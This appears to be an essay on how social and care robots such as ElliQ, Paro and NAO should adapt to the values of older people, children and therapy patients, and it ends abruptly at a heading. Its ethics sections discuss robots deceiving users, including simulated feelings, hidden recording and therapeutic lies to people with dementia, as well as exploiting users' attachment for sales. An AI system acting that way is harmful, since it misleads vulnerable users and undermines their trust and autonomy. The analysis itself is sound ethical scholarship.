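# How social robots should adapt to the values of older people, children and therapy patients

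## The robots, their users, and what adapting to values means

A social robot has a physical body and interacts with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. Some social robots only offer company or play. Others also prompt, coach and encourage a person towards a goal in care, learning or therapy, but leave the physical work to that person. The roboticists David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić introduced the term "socially assistive robots" for this second kind in 2005. Care homes, private homes, schools and clinics use both kinds, often with older people, children and patients. Some of these users find it hard to understand what the robot does, or to refuse it. Designers and care providers therefore have to decide how far the robot should adapt to what each person values, and which protections should apply whatever that person wants.

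Suppose a woman with early dementia lives alone with a small robot on her kitchen table. At eight in the morning, the robot reminds her to take her blood-pressure pill, and she says no. The robot could drop the matter, ask her why, try again after breakfast, coax her, or message her daughter. The right response depends on why she refused, which the robot can't tell from "no" alone. She may dislike swallowing pills on an empty stomach, believe she has already taken it, or be tired of taking orders from a machine. She may also have decided, after months of dizziness, that she would rather have a clear head than lower blood pressure.

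Robots already help people manage medication, meals and exercise at home. A tabletop robot helps Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow in Maryland with early-onset Alzheimer's disease, keep up with ten medications, according to *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, by AARP, the American association for older people. In New Hampshire, a wheeled robot that a university laboratory is testing prompts Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, to eat lunch and drink water, as ABC News reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). When it is time for his workout, the robot asks whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no, so he can refuse but his answer doesn't include the reason.

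### What each kind of robot can change

Paro, a furry robotic seal on sale since 2004, mostly serves people with dementia in care homes. It moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes when someone strokes it. It can also learn its name and learn to repeat actions that have drawn a friendly response, but it adapts only to what pleases the person holding it. Cheaper robot cats and dogs, such as the Joy for All range from the American company Ageless Innovation, make lifelike sounds and movements when touched, but offer little adjustment beyond the choice of animal.

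Tabletop companions can change much more. ElliQ, the robot in Divelbiss's home, is about the size of a small table lamp and has no face; it swivels, nods, lights up and talks. AARP reports that users choose their own health goals and name the people it may contact about their progress. Dor Skuler, who heads its maker, Intuition Robotics, says that it does nothing without the user's permission. But caregivers can also set care goals and receive updates through a separate app, according to a company statement on PR Newswire, so a reminder that a user takes to be the robot's may have come from her daughter. *ElliQ Expands Into Proactive Care With New AI Health Agent* describes a 2026 addition that goes beyond reminders, using continuing conversation to help users take their medication as prescribed, which brings the robot closer to persuasion.

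NAO and QTrobot are humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall, used mainly with children in classrooms and autism therapy. Their software can vary the robot's speech and gestures, the difficulty of a task and the feedback after each attempt. A teacher, therapist or researcher usually picks the program, so the child directly adjusts very little.

*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) found that developers usually add large language models (LLMs), the AI that lets a machine hold open conversation, to existing robots such as NAO or the larger Pepper. The LLM serves as a conversation module, and control of the robot's limited movements stays largely unchanged. Hyodol, a Korean care doll in the shape of a young child, is an example of the earlier scripted approach. It had about 7,000 scripted dialogues in 2021, according to Asia Business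 Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. An LLM-based robot composes its replies, and can draw on earlier conversations, change its turn-taking and choose topics to suit one listener. Its behaviour can therefore vary in more ways than a settings menu could list.

A language model also fails in ways that a script does not. Swedish older adults who talked with a robot running GPT-3.5, now a very old model, experienced interruptions, incoherent answers and outdated information. Newer models should do better on some of this, but the research lags behind them. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of LLM-driven robots and judged the field largely exploratory, with methods and measures that vary between studies.

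### How many are in use

Official statistics barely cover these robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, registered 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024. Of these, 97% did household tasks, which leaves roughly 600,000 for every other use. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists only 536 for care at home. The federation's next release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), put consumer sales at almost 34.2 million in 2025, but IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. It also samples suppliers without scaling the result up to the whole industry, so the 536 is best read as a minimum.

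Makers and public agencies report far larger numbers. Ageless Innovation counts 750,000 "adoptions" of its robot pets, according to Current 94.3's *Robotic companion pets from Ageless Innovation reach 750000 adoptions*. New York's state office for the aging alone had handed out 31,500 animatronic pets by 2024, McKnight's Senior Living reported. Hyodol's maker says about 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). The adoption figure is a running total of robots shipped, including any that have since stopped working. Even if many no longer work, the most common social robot in elder care appears to be a toy-like cat or dog that can hardly adapt. Robots that can learn about their user over time are much rarer.

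Public funding is now bringing the more capable robots to more people. The Korean city of Daejeon planned to give out 1,000 care robots from January 2025, after a pilot with 500, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon City Provides 'AI Care Robot Kkumdori' for Elderly Living Alone*. In March 2026, Washington became the first US state to cover ElliQ through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, according to Pluribus News's *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*. An agency that pays for a robot has its own aims, such as fewer hospital visits or earlier warning of a death at home, which the person who receives the robot may not share.

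### Three groups of users

Older people are the least uniform of the three groups. Most have no dementia and manage their own lives well. If they are vulnerable to a robot, the cause is more likely to be isolation, frailty or reliance on whoever supplied it. Dementia adds a difficulty because what a person wants can change from day to day. A man who refuses a bath on Monday may ask for one on Tuesday, and a woman who guarded her privacy all her life may want to talk to anyone on a bad afternoon. A preference that was accurate when the robot stored it may soon be out of date.

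Adapting to children's values is difficult because those values are still forming, partly in response to whatever surrounds them. If a robot lets a seven-year-old win every game because she hates losing, it adapts to her but also influences how she will handle losing at ten. Parents make many decisions for her, but she should have more say as she grows up, so a setting that suits her this year may soon be wrong for her.

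A therapy patient may want to do exactly what the treatment is supposed to change. Someone with social anxiety may want to put off a phone call, and someone recovering from a stroke may want to reach for a cup with the good arm. A robot that followed those wishes would defeat the therapy. But many such patients can make their own decisions and have agreed to be pushed. Saying "Not today" in the middle of an exercise therefore differs from saying "I want to stop treatment", and the robot has to allow for both. The groups also overlap, since an autistic child who practises conversation with a QTrobot is both a child and a therapy patient.

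### Value, preference and need

A value is something a person considers important in life. The woman with the pill may value having a clear head, or running her own household. A preference means liking one option more than another in a particular situation. For example, she would rather take the pill after breakfast, with tea. A need is something a person will be harmed without, whether or not they want it. If her doctor is right about her risk of a stroke, she needs to keep her blood pressure under control.

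The robot can easily meet the preference by waiting an hour. The value is harder to adapt to, because it may conflict with the need and with another of her values. She may care just as much about staying in her own home, and a stroke could make that impossible. An instruction to adapt to her values could then mean either accepting her refusal or urging her to take the pill, and it gives no way to decide between them. The robot also observes only what she says and does. Repeated refusals at eight o'clock are decent evidence of a preference about the time, but weak evidence of what matters to her in life.

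Whether her refusal should stand depends largely on her decision-making capacity, meaning her ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis of dementia is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. She may have the capacity to refuse a pill this morning but not this evening, or to decide about the pill but not about the sale of her house. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also requires that she can retain the relevant information long enough to decide, and it does not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. If she has capacity, her refusal stands, even when her doctor thinks it foolish. Otherwise, a proxy (a relative, carer or clinician who decides for her) has to step in, and should still take account of what she has cared about. Somebody has to talk with her about the decision to find out whether she has capacity,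 but a reminder robot will usually have registered her refusal and responded to it before that happens.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

Engineers have several ways of making a robot fit its user, and the differences matter because they move control from one party to another. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, separate them by who starts the change, what the change rests on and what lasts afterwards. Applied to the pill reminder, their distinctions look like this:

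| | Who starts the change | What it rests on | What lasts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customisation | The user | Explicit settings | The setting, until someone alters it | She moves the reminder to nine o'clock |
| Adaptation | The robot | Cues from the surroundings, or data about people in general | Usually no record of her in particular | The robot speaks louder because the radio is on |
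| Personalisation | The robot | Inferences about one individual | A user model that the robot keeps updating | After two weeks of refusals before breakfast, the robot waits until she has eaten |

Real systems mix these, and Andriella and colleagues describe the terms as regions on a continuum. ElliQ, for example, has health goals, which are customisation, and remembers the name of Divelbiss's cat, which is at least a step towards personalisation.

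Customisation is the most transparent approach, since users know what they changed, but it also requires the most effort from them. People without the time, confidence or technical skill to work the settings lose out, and people with dementia are likely to be among them. Personalisation spares users that effort, but it lets the robot draw conclusions about them that they may never see, which is the source of its risks, including manipulation and loss of privacy. A middle course is for the robot to propose a change and a person to confirm it, but that slows the process, and people's answers can contradict one another.

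The user model, the robot's stored information about one person, typically holds preferences, habits and traits such as age or personality, but not values. A robot can personalise its voice, timing and small talk very well and still have no representation of why the person says no. A user model also takes time to build. A robot that meets a child for a single lesson can adapt to the noise in the room or to children in general, but it has too little information about that child to personalise much.

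### What a physical body adds

A phone can remind someone to take a pill, but many studies have found that people respond differently to a robot because it has a body. Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies, as summarised by Andriella and colleagues, found that people perceive an agent more favourably when it is physical than when it is virtual, and that task performance can improve too. In one experiment, children showed more empathy for a robot than for an on-screen version of it. In healthcare settings, people followed instructions more from a robot than from a tablet, and trusted the robot more. That last result is the most relevant to the woman at her kitchen table, because whatever makes a robot good at getting her to take her pills could also make it harder for her to refuse.

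Findings on trust are mixed. One study found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, though trust in the robot rose over later sessions. Another found no significant difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker, but people were more willing to keep using the robot after a breakdown. In a study of children playing games, a physical body made no significant difference to attraction or involvement, and the children enjoyed the physical agent more only when it gestured.

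Lima and colleagues, whose work Qiu and colleagues describe, compared a smart speaker, a virtual face on a tablet and a robot in dementia care. Verbal engagement was above 94% with all three. The robot was the most mentally demanding because participants had to remember its name to wake it, a burden that a different way of waking it would remove. But because engagement was so high with all three devices, the study had little room to show any advantage of having a physical body.

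Andriella and colleagues conclude that embodiment "actively amplifies" the social and emotional effects of artificial agents, a somewhat stronger claim than this mixed evidence supports. They also note that most human-robot studies involve brief encounters and a narrow task, whereas a care robot may stay in someone's home for years. The closest evidence on combining embodiment with personalisation comes from Leyzberg and colleagues, who found that people learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a robot in the room than when it was a voice or a figure on a screen. They measured learning, so it is still unclear whether a woman who has refused her pill would give in sooner to a robot than to a phone.

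## Ethical arguments about whose values count, deception and attachment

If a robot is better than a phone at getting people to take their pills, its makers have to decide whose idea of a good outcome it should serve. The user, her daughter, her doctor and the agency that paid for the robot may all want different things. Philosophers disagree about whose judgement should prevail, partly because they have different users in mind.

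### Putting the user's autonomy first

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) named six values that a companion robot for frail older people living at home should promote. They ranked autonomy, the user's freedom to make their own choices, above the others. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a household robot called Care-O-bot for this role.

| Value | What it means | What the ranking implies for the robot |
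| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Setting goals in life and choosing the means | The user's routine and choices are its starting point |
| Independence | Carrying out goals without other people's permission, help or resources | It can make up for weak legs, but not for lack of money |
| Enablement | Having access to the means of realising goals and choices | It may decline to do what she can do herself, depending on what she agreed to beforehand |
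| Safety | Being readily able to avoid pain or harm | She can switch off its prompts to use a walking frame |
| Privacy | Pursuing goals unobserved | It normally reports nothing to outsiders without her permission |
| Social connectedness | Regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers she chooses to meet | She decides whom to see, and may choose nobody |

One argument for respecting older people's own choices rests on equal treatment. A middle-aged man who relies on his daughter for meals and laundry still chooses his own friends, even if she disapproves of them. Anyone who wants to treat an older person differently has to identify something about age that makes her less able to run her own life. Poor mobility and a worse memory aren't enough, because forgetful forty-year-olds still make their own decisions.

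Sorell and Draper argue that safety should not usually override an older person's choices, because many threats to safety end in minor or survivable harm. If a woman would rather risk a week of bruises than stay in her chair, the robot should let her get up. They accept that a fall at 90 does more damage than a fall at 45, but they still want a high threshold for interference, since a cautious enough regime would leave an old person with hardly any choices. On medication, they suggest that a sensor could alert the user to missed tablets without alerting a remote carer. A competent woman could then decide for herself whether to take the pill and whether to tell her daughter.

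The ranking has exceptions. Sorell and Draper allow that a robot may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. They also agree that a lifting robot should refuse to drop its user off a balcony, even if she has thought her request through, because the robot normally couldn't tell whether she had. But if a robot's inability to judge capacity justifies overriding that request, it also matters every day for a user with early dementia. Sorell and Draper restrict their framework to people with near-complete cognitive function, so it may cover the woman with the pill for only part of the day.

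Rehabilitation raises another difficulty, because physiotherapists coax and sometimes coerce patients through movements they would rather skip. Sorell and Draper base their answer on what the user agreed to when the robot arrived. That works for a stroke patient who asked for a strict coach, until the patient wants to stop altogether. If the robot also provides company and reminders, a patient who sends it back because the exercises have become unbearable loses those too. Sorell and Draper place the burden of proof on relatives and carers who want a veto, a ranking that older people and carers later discussed in focus groups.

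### Judging the care around the robot

A robot could respect every choice its user makes and still leave her worse off. Suppose a woman's daughter used to phone at eight each morning to remind her to take a pill. The daughter would notice when her mother sounded low, ask about breakfast and agree that the pill could wait. A robot that replaces the call gives the reminder reliably, but nobody hears the mother's voice in the morning.

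The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe developed a method that can reveal such losses. It is a care-centred version of value sensitive design, an approach in which designers take account of human values throughout their work. She takes four elements of good care from the political theorist Joan Tronto. According to *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, attentiveness is the carer's ability to recognise a need, responsibility is the concern to meet it, and competence is the ability to do so. Reciprocity means that the person receiving care can guide the person giving it. In KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, slides from a talk on the method, the designer first describes how the four elements appear in the present practice, with its particular people and place, then describes the robot, and then works out how the elements would appear with the robot in use.

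In the pill example, competence probably goes up, while attentiveness falls unless the daughter keeps phoning for other reasons. Reciprocity depends on whether the robot can accept "after breakfast" as an answer. Starting from the present practice stops enthusiasts from comparing the robot with no care at all when a nurse already calls every day, and critics from comparing it with a devoted companion the user has never had. Van Wynsberghe also requires the designer to show that the practice the robot enters counts as care. A robot used mainly to log for an insurer whether someone is at home would presumably fail this requirement.

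*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* contains two criticisms of van Wynsberghe's approach. Its closed list of four elements leaves out other values that may matter in care, although she and Filippo Santoni de Sio later made room for individual autonomy. Its focus on the carer and the person cared for also misses the health system and the technology companies now behind the robot. Another problem is who decides whether a gain is worth a loss. If the mother prefers the robot because her daughter nags, then judged by the four elements, her care may be worse, but Sorell and Draper would give her what she wants. A user's own preference seems the better guide if she has capacity and knows what she is giving up.

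### Choosing with other people's help

The nagging daughter may also be the person who helps her mother work out what she wants. Philosophers who defend relational autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, observe that people learn to choose, and keep choosing, through their relationships. The mother says no when she is alone and prompted to take her pill. If someone who remembers last winter's dizzy spells asks her why, she may realize that she objects only to this pill and would gladly try another.

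*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that when an older person tells a cleaner where to put an armchair, she experiences this small control over her life as autonomy partly because another human being has given weight to her wish. A robot could put the chair in the same spot but, on this view, couldn't give her that recognition. The argument seems too strong if applied to every wish, since few people need recognition when they switch on a light. But it explains how someone could live in a home where machines carry out all her instructions and still feel that she doesn't count.

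Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, takes a relational view of care robots and points out that a robot can strengthen one aspect of a person's autonomy while weakening another. If it stops a confused man from leaving the building, it may protect the life he wants to keep living while blocking the choice he is making now. Li also takes the autonomy of care staff into account. A caregiver in a nursing home in Suzhou, China, described a toileting robot that made people lie still and rubbed their skin. The staff eventually took the job back. Residents who couldn't refuse such a machine themselves would depend on staff to refuse it for them.

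Relatives can also use the relational view to excuse interference, because they can describe almost any pressure as support. One test is whether the help makes the woman better able to reach a conclusion that her daughter dislikes. A robot that asked the woman what bothered her about the pill would pass, but one that told her how upset her daughter would be probably wouldn't. This test assumes that she can still weigh an answer, and Li notes that it remains unclear how far people with severe mental impairment can exercise autonomy. For them, the argument is often about what they wanted before the impairment.

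### Earlier wishes and present ones

Ronald Dworkin discussed this conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993) through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, repeatedly painted much the same picture, and leafed through novels without following them. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and then fell seriously ill. He argued that her doctors should follow the document. He distinguished people's experiential interests, in how life feels, from their critical interests, in what makes their life as a whole a good one. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so on Dworkin's account her earlier view keeps its authority.

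Rebecca Dresser objected in 1995 that many people live without such an overall plan, and that a healthy person who tries to imagine life with dementia may get it wrong. Margo's doctors can see that her present pleasure is real. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin had underestimated what people with dementia can still do. Someone can care about something, take pride in it and think it would be a mistake to stop caring, without being able to tell the story of her whole life. If so, she still has values now, and other people should help her live by them.

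Suppose a retired headmistress once told her son that nobody should ever placate her with a toy. Now, at 84, she smiles as she strokes a robotic seal. Dworkin's reasoning gives the son some ground for taking the seal away, while Dresser's favours letting her keep it. Jaworska's would require someone to find out whether she merely enjoys the seal or has come to care about it.

Dresser seems right about the seal. Taking it away would deprive the woman of a pleasure to protect a dignity whose loss she doesn't feel, and staff who leave it with her can still remove it later. Privacy is a harder case for Dresser. If the headmistress guarded her private life for decades and now chats to a robot about her marriage, deleting the recordings honours her earlier wish and takes nothing from her that she would notice. Nobody can take back a recording that has reached her neighbours. Earlier wishes therefore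 deserve more weight when honouring them takes little from the person now and ignoring them could do lasting damage. To follow that rule, a robot would have to record in its user model both what she used to want and what she wants now.

### The child's open future

A child has no earlier competent self to consult. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that adults should instead consider the person she will become. Some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, belong to that future adult, and until she grows up, other people must protect them by not closing off her options too soon. Feinberg called this the child's right to an open future, and it limits parents as well as outsiders.

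Protecting a child's chance to acquire new values would also limit value adaptation. If a robot learned that a six-year-old loves dinosaurs and hates sums, and then talked only about dinosaurs, it would fit his values very well but make him less likely to acquire others. The same objection would apply if a father set the robot to steer his daughter away from science, even though he is her proxy.

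The philosopher Claudia Mills replied to Feinberg that nobody can keep every future open. A child who spends hours practising the violin has less time for football, and one who samples everything may never learn to love anything. Her criticism doesn't apply to the more modest claim that a robot shouldn't weaken abilities that almost any adult life requires. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) worry about one of these, the ability to get on with other people. A child who spends too much time with a companion that always agrees and listens, and puts up with selfishness, may miss out on the give and take of friendship and come to prefer the robot.

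They admit that this is speculative, because ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers restrict children to robot companions. Their indirect evidence comes from Romanian orphanages and from Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys, which had only wire or cloth "mothers" for company. Both cases involved extreme deprivation, so they are a good reason not to leave a baby with a robot all day, but weak evidence about a child who has parents and classmates and spends half an hour with a robot after school.

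### What counts as deception

Emotional deception means giving users the false impression that a robot has feelings or cares about them, as a companion that always listens can do. Sparrow and Sparrow made a case against it that later writers still answer. They argue that robots can't love or care about anyone, so people who feel loved by a robot believe something false, whether consciously or not. Most people want to have friends, and believing that they have friends doesn't satisfy that wish. The robot may therefore make them happier without making them better off, and anyone who sets out to deceive them in this way is treating them as objects to manipulate, even if the aim is their happiness.

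Sparrow and Sparrow draw on Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could supply any experience its user wanted. They think most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for it. They also hold that everyone has a duty to see the world as it is, so even a pleasant illusion involves a minor moral failure.

Sparrow and Sparrow's argument is weakest in its claim that the comfort a robot gives depends on a false belief. A man who strokes Paro, the robotic seal, may enjoy the fur and the memory of a dog he once had without believing anything false. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people can enjoy a robot without being deceived, but compare this pleasure to having an interesting view from the window, too slight to improve anyone's life for long. That prediction could be wrong. A duty to see the world accurately is also hard to apply to people with advanced dementia, because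 nobody can have a duty to do something they can't.

Sharkey and Sharkey think a robot can deceive people even if its makers never meant to fool anyone, because people can acquire false beliefs that nobody intended. Birds, for example, leave the edible viceroy butterfly alone because it looks like the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia take ordinary baby dolls for real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them, which the dolls' designers presumably never planned. In 2017, Sorell and Draper proposed a stricter definition, by which deception requires someone to deliberately create the belief that the robot is a real person or animal. This seems too strict, because a woman can know that Paro isn't a seal and still believe that it is fond of her, and that belief could be enough to keep her at home with it when her friends call.

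Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception is wrong when it does harm. They accept evidence that robot pets can improve well-being, and they do not object to show robots that amuse a crowd. They suggest prohibiting sensitive uses, such as those involving young children or vulnerable older people, until the maker produces convincing evidence of benefit, much as drug companies must. A robot can also do harm without creating a false belief. Their earlier paper, *Granny and the robots*, raises infantilisation alongside deception. A woman who knows that her robot is a toy may still feel that the staff are treating her like a child.

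In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher thinks that critics have lumped together three kinds of deception. In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the outside world, for instance by falsely telling a patient that her doctor has just rung about her pill. In superficial state deception, it suggests a feeling or ability that it lacks, for instance by saying it has been worrying about her. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability that it has, for instance by turning its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. For Danaher, a signal is deceptive only if it violates the expectations that people normally attach to it and serves some further purpose, whether the robot's or someone else's.

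Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle object most to simulated feelings, but Danaher argues that these usually aren't deceptive. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so people can judge a partner's love only by how the partner behaves. If a robot consistently behaved like a friend across enough situations, people would have the same grounds for treating it as a friend as they have with a human. He calls this view ethical behaviourism and presents it as a claim about evidence that leaves open what feelings are. He also discusses Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who hold that emotional cues help two parties coordinate and that people respond to them automatically, without necessarily holding a false belief.

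Behaviour is good evidence of a feeling only if the feeling helps to explain it. A puppy whimpers because something is wrong, but a designer may make a robot whimper because buyers find the sound hard to ignore, whether or not the robot feels anything. Danaher overlooks this difference when he compares robots with human partners. He concedes that a robot may show some signs of affection without doing everything a friend would, but he would call such affection incomplete rather than false. A lonely user may not draw that distinction when a tabletop robot says it cares about her but does nothing when she stops eating. Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*, also disputes Danaher's treatment of simulated states.

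Danaher worries most about robots' hidden abilities and reserves the word "betrayal" for them. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which a man woos a woman with letters someone else wrote. The question applies to ElliQ's reminders, since a user who doesn't know that a friendly prompt may come from her daughter can't take that into account when she answers.

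Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, gives a relational reply, comparing such technology to stage magic. The designer is like a magician, but the audience helps to create the illusion and often knows that it is one. On this view, we should judge the performance that designer, machine and user put on together. The comparison suits visitors to a robot show, but Sharkey and Sharkey object that it suits small children and people with cognitive limitations much less well. They seem right, since someone who doesn't realise he is at a magic show can hardly have agreed to take part.

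Knowledge may not fully protect other adults either. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that faces and lifelike movement trigger social responses that people can't easily suppress, just as viewers form bonds with film characters they know aren't real. If so, a user could fully understand her robot, agree to have it in the house, and still be influenced by it in ways she doesn't want.

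### White lies in dementia care

Human carers also deceive people with dementia, often out of kindness. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) gives the example of a carer who, when a resident asks where her dead mother is, replies that she will come tomorrow. In early dementia, carers generally try to keep the person in touch with reality, for instance by mentioning the date or the weather. In later stages the truth can cause great distress, and some carers turn to "therapeutic lying", or lying for the person's benefit.

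A robot that fully imitated a good carer would then sometimes lie. According to Cox and colleagues, Andreas Matthias permits this only if the lie serves the patient's best interests, increases her autonomy, leads to no harm and is transparent. The answer about the mother might serve the patient's interests and avoid harm. It is less clear how it would increase her autonomy, except perhaps by leaving her calm enough to decide what to do with her afternoon. Transparency is the hardest condition to meet, because a lie she can see through won't comfort her. Her family could know and approve, or she could have agreed to such lies soon after her diagnosis, but counting either as transparency stretches the condition a long way. Hiding a blood-pressure pill in jam more clearly fails the autonomy condition, because it takes the decision away from her.

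Carers' habits are an uncertain guide for robots. In Norwegian nursing homes, Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen found staff distracting residents with photographs while washing them, going along with their mistaken beliefs, pressuring them, offering rewards, and threatening to send them back to their rooms. They also found residents in deep, low chairs that they couldn't get out of alone. A robot that copied everything carers do would also copy the threats. Cox and colleagues observe that a shortage of staff may explain some of these practices, and that they would be harder to defend if robots did them.

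To lie well, the robot would also have to judge who can bear the truth, and on which days. Lies become less effective with repetition, so it would need to invent new ones, and Cox and colleagues doubt whether people would accept a machine with that much freedom. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, published in Technology and Society, the roboticist Ronald Arkin asks whether good intentions towards patients with dementia justify giving a robot the capacity to deceive at all, and notes that researchers had no guidelines on the subject. Often the robot could give an honest reply instead, such as "You're missing your mother. What was she like?" This avoids both the lie and the bad news, and might calm the resident just as well.

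Cox and colleagues cite research in which people involved with nursing homes worried that residents would mistake robot pets for real animals, but mostly became comfortable after seeing the pets in use. Their acceptance of robot pets is weak evidence that they would accept a talking machine that lies about the dead.

### Three objections to attachment

Even if a robot never lies, its user may grow attached to it. Critics may object that the bond depends on a false belief, that it displaces other people in the user's life, or that it exposes the user to loss and commercial pressure. These objections need separate answers because a remedy for one may not address the others.

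The objection about false belief repeats Sparrow and Sparrow's argument, and the natural reply is that people get attached to objects they know are only objects. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves cite research on people who bonded with remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots and with robot vacuum cleaners. Sorell and Draper describe a child who feels less alone in bed with a cuddly toy, even after years of handling have reduced it to a lump of cloth. Readers grieve for characters they know are fictional. But unlike a toy or a novel, a social robot can greet people by name and tell them it missed them.

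The comparison with pets partly supports the critics, because a dog has needs and desires of its own. Sparrow and Sparrow think that such independent demands help make a relationship worth having, and that something its owner can switch off at will remains a thing. That may show that a robot is a poorer companion than a dog, but not that its owner is mistaken about it. Her attachment rests at least partly on an error if she would be hurt to learn that the robot feels nothing, but probably doesn't if she wouldn't mind.

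A resident may know exactly what her robot is and still lose human contact when it replaces the cleaner who used to stop for a chat. Sparrow and Sparrow thought such replacement was inevitable in practice, for economic reasons. Staff made up 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities, so managers under pressure would use robots to cut staff hours, whatever the engineers intended. Frail people get much of their human contact from the people who wash them or clean their rooms, so even a robot that only did chores could leave them lonelier. Relatives may also visit less if they think the robot is keeping her company. Nearly twenty years later, the University of Oxford's *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025) still lists the replacement of human care among the main concerns.

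Defenders answer that a robot can bring people together, as a family dog often does. *Heartstrings and Hardware*, by Abbasian and Ashar, recommends LOVOT, a soft, wide-eyed robot, for sparking conversation and easing anxiety while people continue to provide the care. Researchers in British Columbia introduced it to people with dementia and their relatives. And someone who has no visitors has little company to lose. But these arguments describe how a care home could use a robot, and Sparrow and Sparrow were predicting what homes would actually do. A home could meet their objection by committing to keep the same hours of human care. The danger is more direct in autism therapy. Berzuk and colleagues cite researchers who used a NAO robot with an autistic child and warned that children might come to prefer robots to people, which would defeat the purpose of the treatment.

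Asking users whether they like their robots is not enough. Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people questions experts at length and then compares robots with plausible alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers. Asking whether they would prefer a robot to nobody would misrepresent the choice. Robert Sparrow also warns in *Robots in aged care* that other people's design decisions shape the options older people have.

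Even a user who has no illusions about the robot, and whose family visits as often as before, can lose it if it breaks or its maker ends the service. Pet owners face loss as well, and most would say that the years with the dog were worth the grief. But a robot, unlike a dog or a finished novel, can be lost because of a company's decision. In 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed the chatbot's capacity for erotic conversation. Berzuk and colleagues report that the outcry was so severe that the company felt it had to post information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for longer-standing users.

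A bond also gives the maker influence over the user. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned that a company could exploit people's trust in a robot to sell them its products, and Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that one-sided emotional bonds can encourage impulse buying. A child may also tell secrets to an internet-connected doll, which, unlike an ordinary teddy bear, can pass them on.

Rules could remove much of this danger without discouraging attachment. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a law to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them, for example into buying things. They are less confident about making the robot repeat that it is only a machine, because this might not prevent attachment and could spoil the comfort people get from the robot. Abbasian and Ashar ask who should be responsible for the emotional effects, since the developer, the care home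 and the staff could each blame the others.

### Which premises evidence could test

Research cannot settle some of these disagreements, such as whether a comforting illusion is bad in itself, whether Margo's earlier wishes bind her now, or how much safety an adult may trade for freedom. Other premises in these arguments are predictions about people and institutions. One is the claim that users are in fact deceived, which only studies of users can settle.

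| Premise | What would support it | What would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent users who control their own prompts mostly risk minor harm | Users who switch prompts off have no more serious falls or hospital stays than others | Serious injuries or illnesses rise among them |
| Talking with relatives helps people with dementia to choose | They understand the options better afterwards, and sometimes disagree with the relative | They mostly repeat what the relative wants |
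| People with dementia can still value things | They defend a choice as important and hold to it on different days, even at some cost | Their choices shift with mood or with whoever is in the room |
| Agreeable robots hold back children's social learning | Over several years, children who use them handle disagreement worse than similar children who don't | The two groups do equally well, or the robot users do better |
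| Comfort from a robot depends on a false belief | The comfort fades once users understand that the robot feels nothing | Users who consistently call it a machine gain just as much |
| White lies spare people with dementia distress | Residents stay calmer than after honest distraction or sympathy | Honest replies work equally well, or the lies lead to mistrust |
| Robots displace human company | Staff hours or family visits fall after a robot arrives, compared with similar homes without one | Hours and visits hold steady, or residents talk more with one another |
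| Attachment exposes users to loss and commercial pressure | More attached users suffer more when the robot goes, and buy more at its suggestion | Distress is brief, and attached users refuse its suggestions as often as others do |

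## What users, families and care staff say they want

Researchers have asked older people, their relatives and care staff about some of these disputes. Nearly all participants agreed that an older person who can decide for herself should usually make the final decision. They disagreed about how hard a robot may try to persuade her first, and whom it should tell if she refuses. Most participants had never lived with the robots they were discussing, and many were answering on someone else's behalf.

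### When someone refuses

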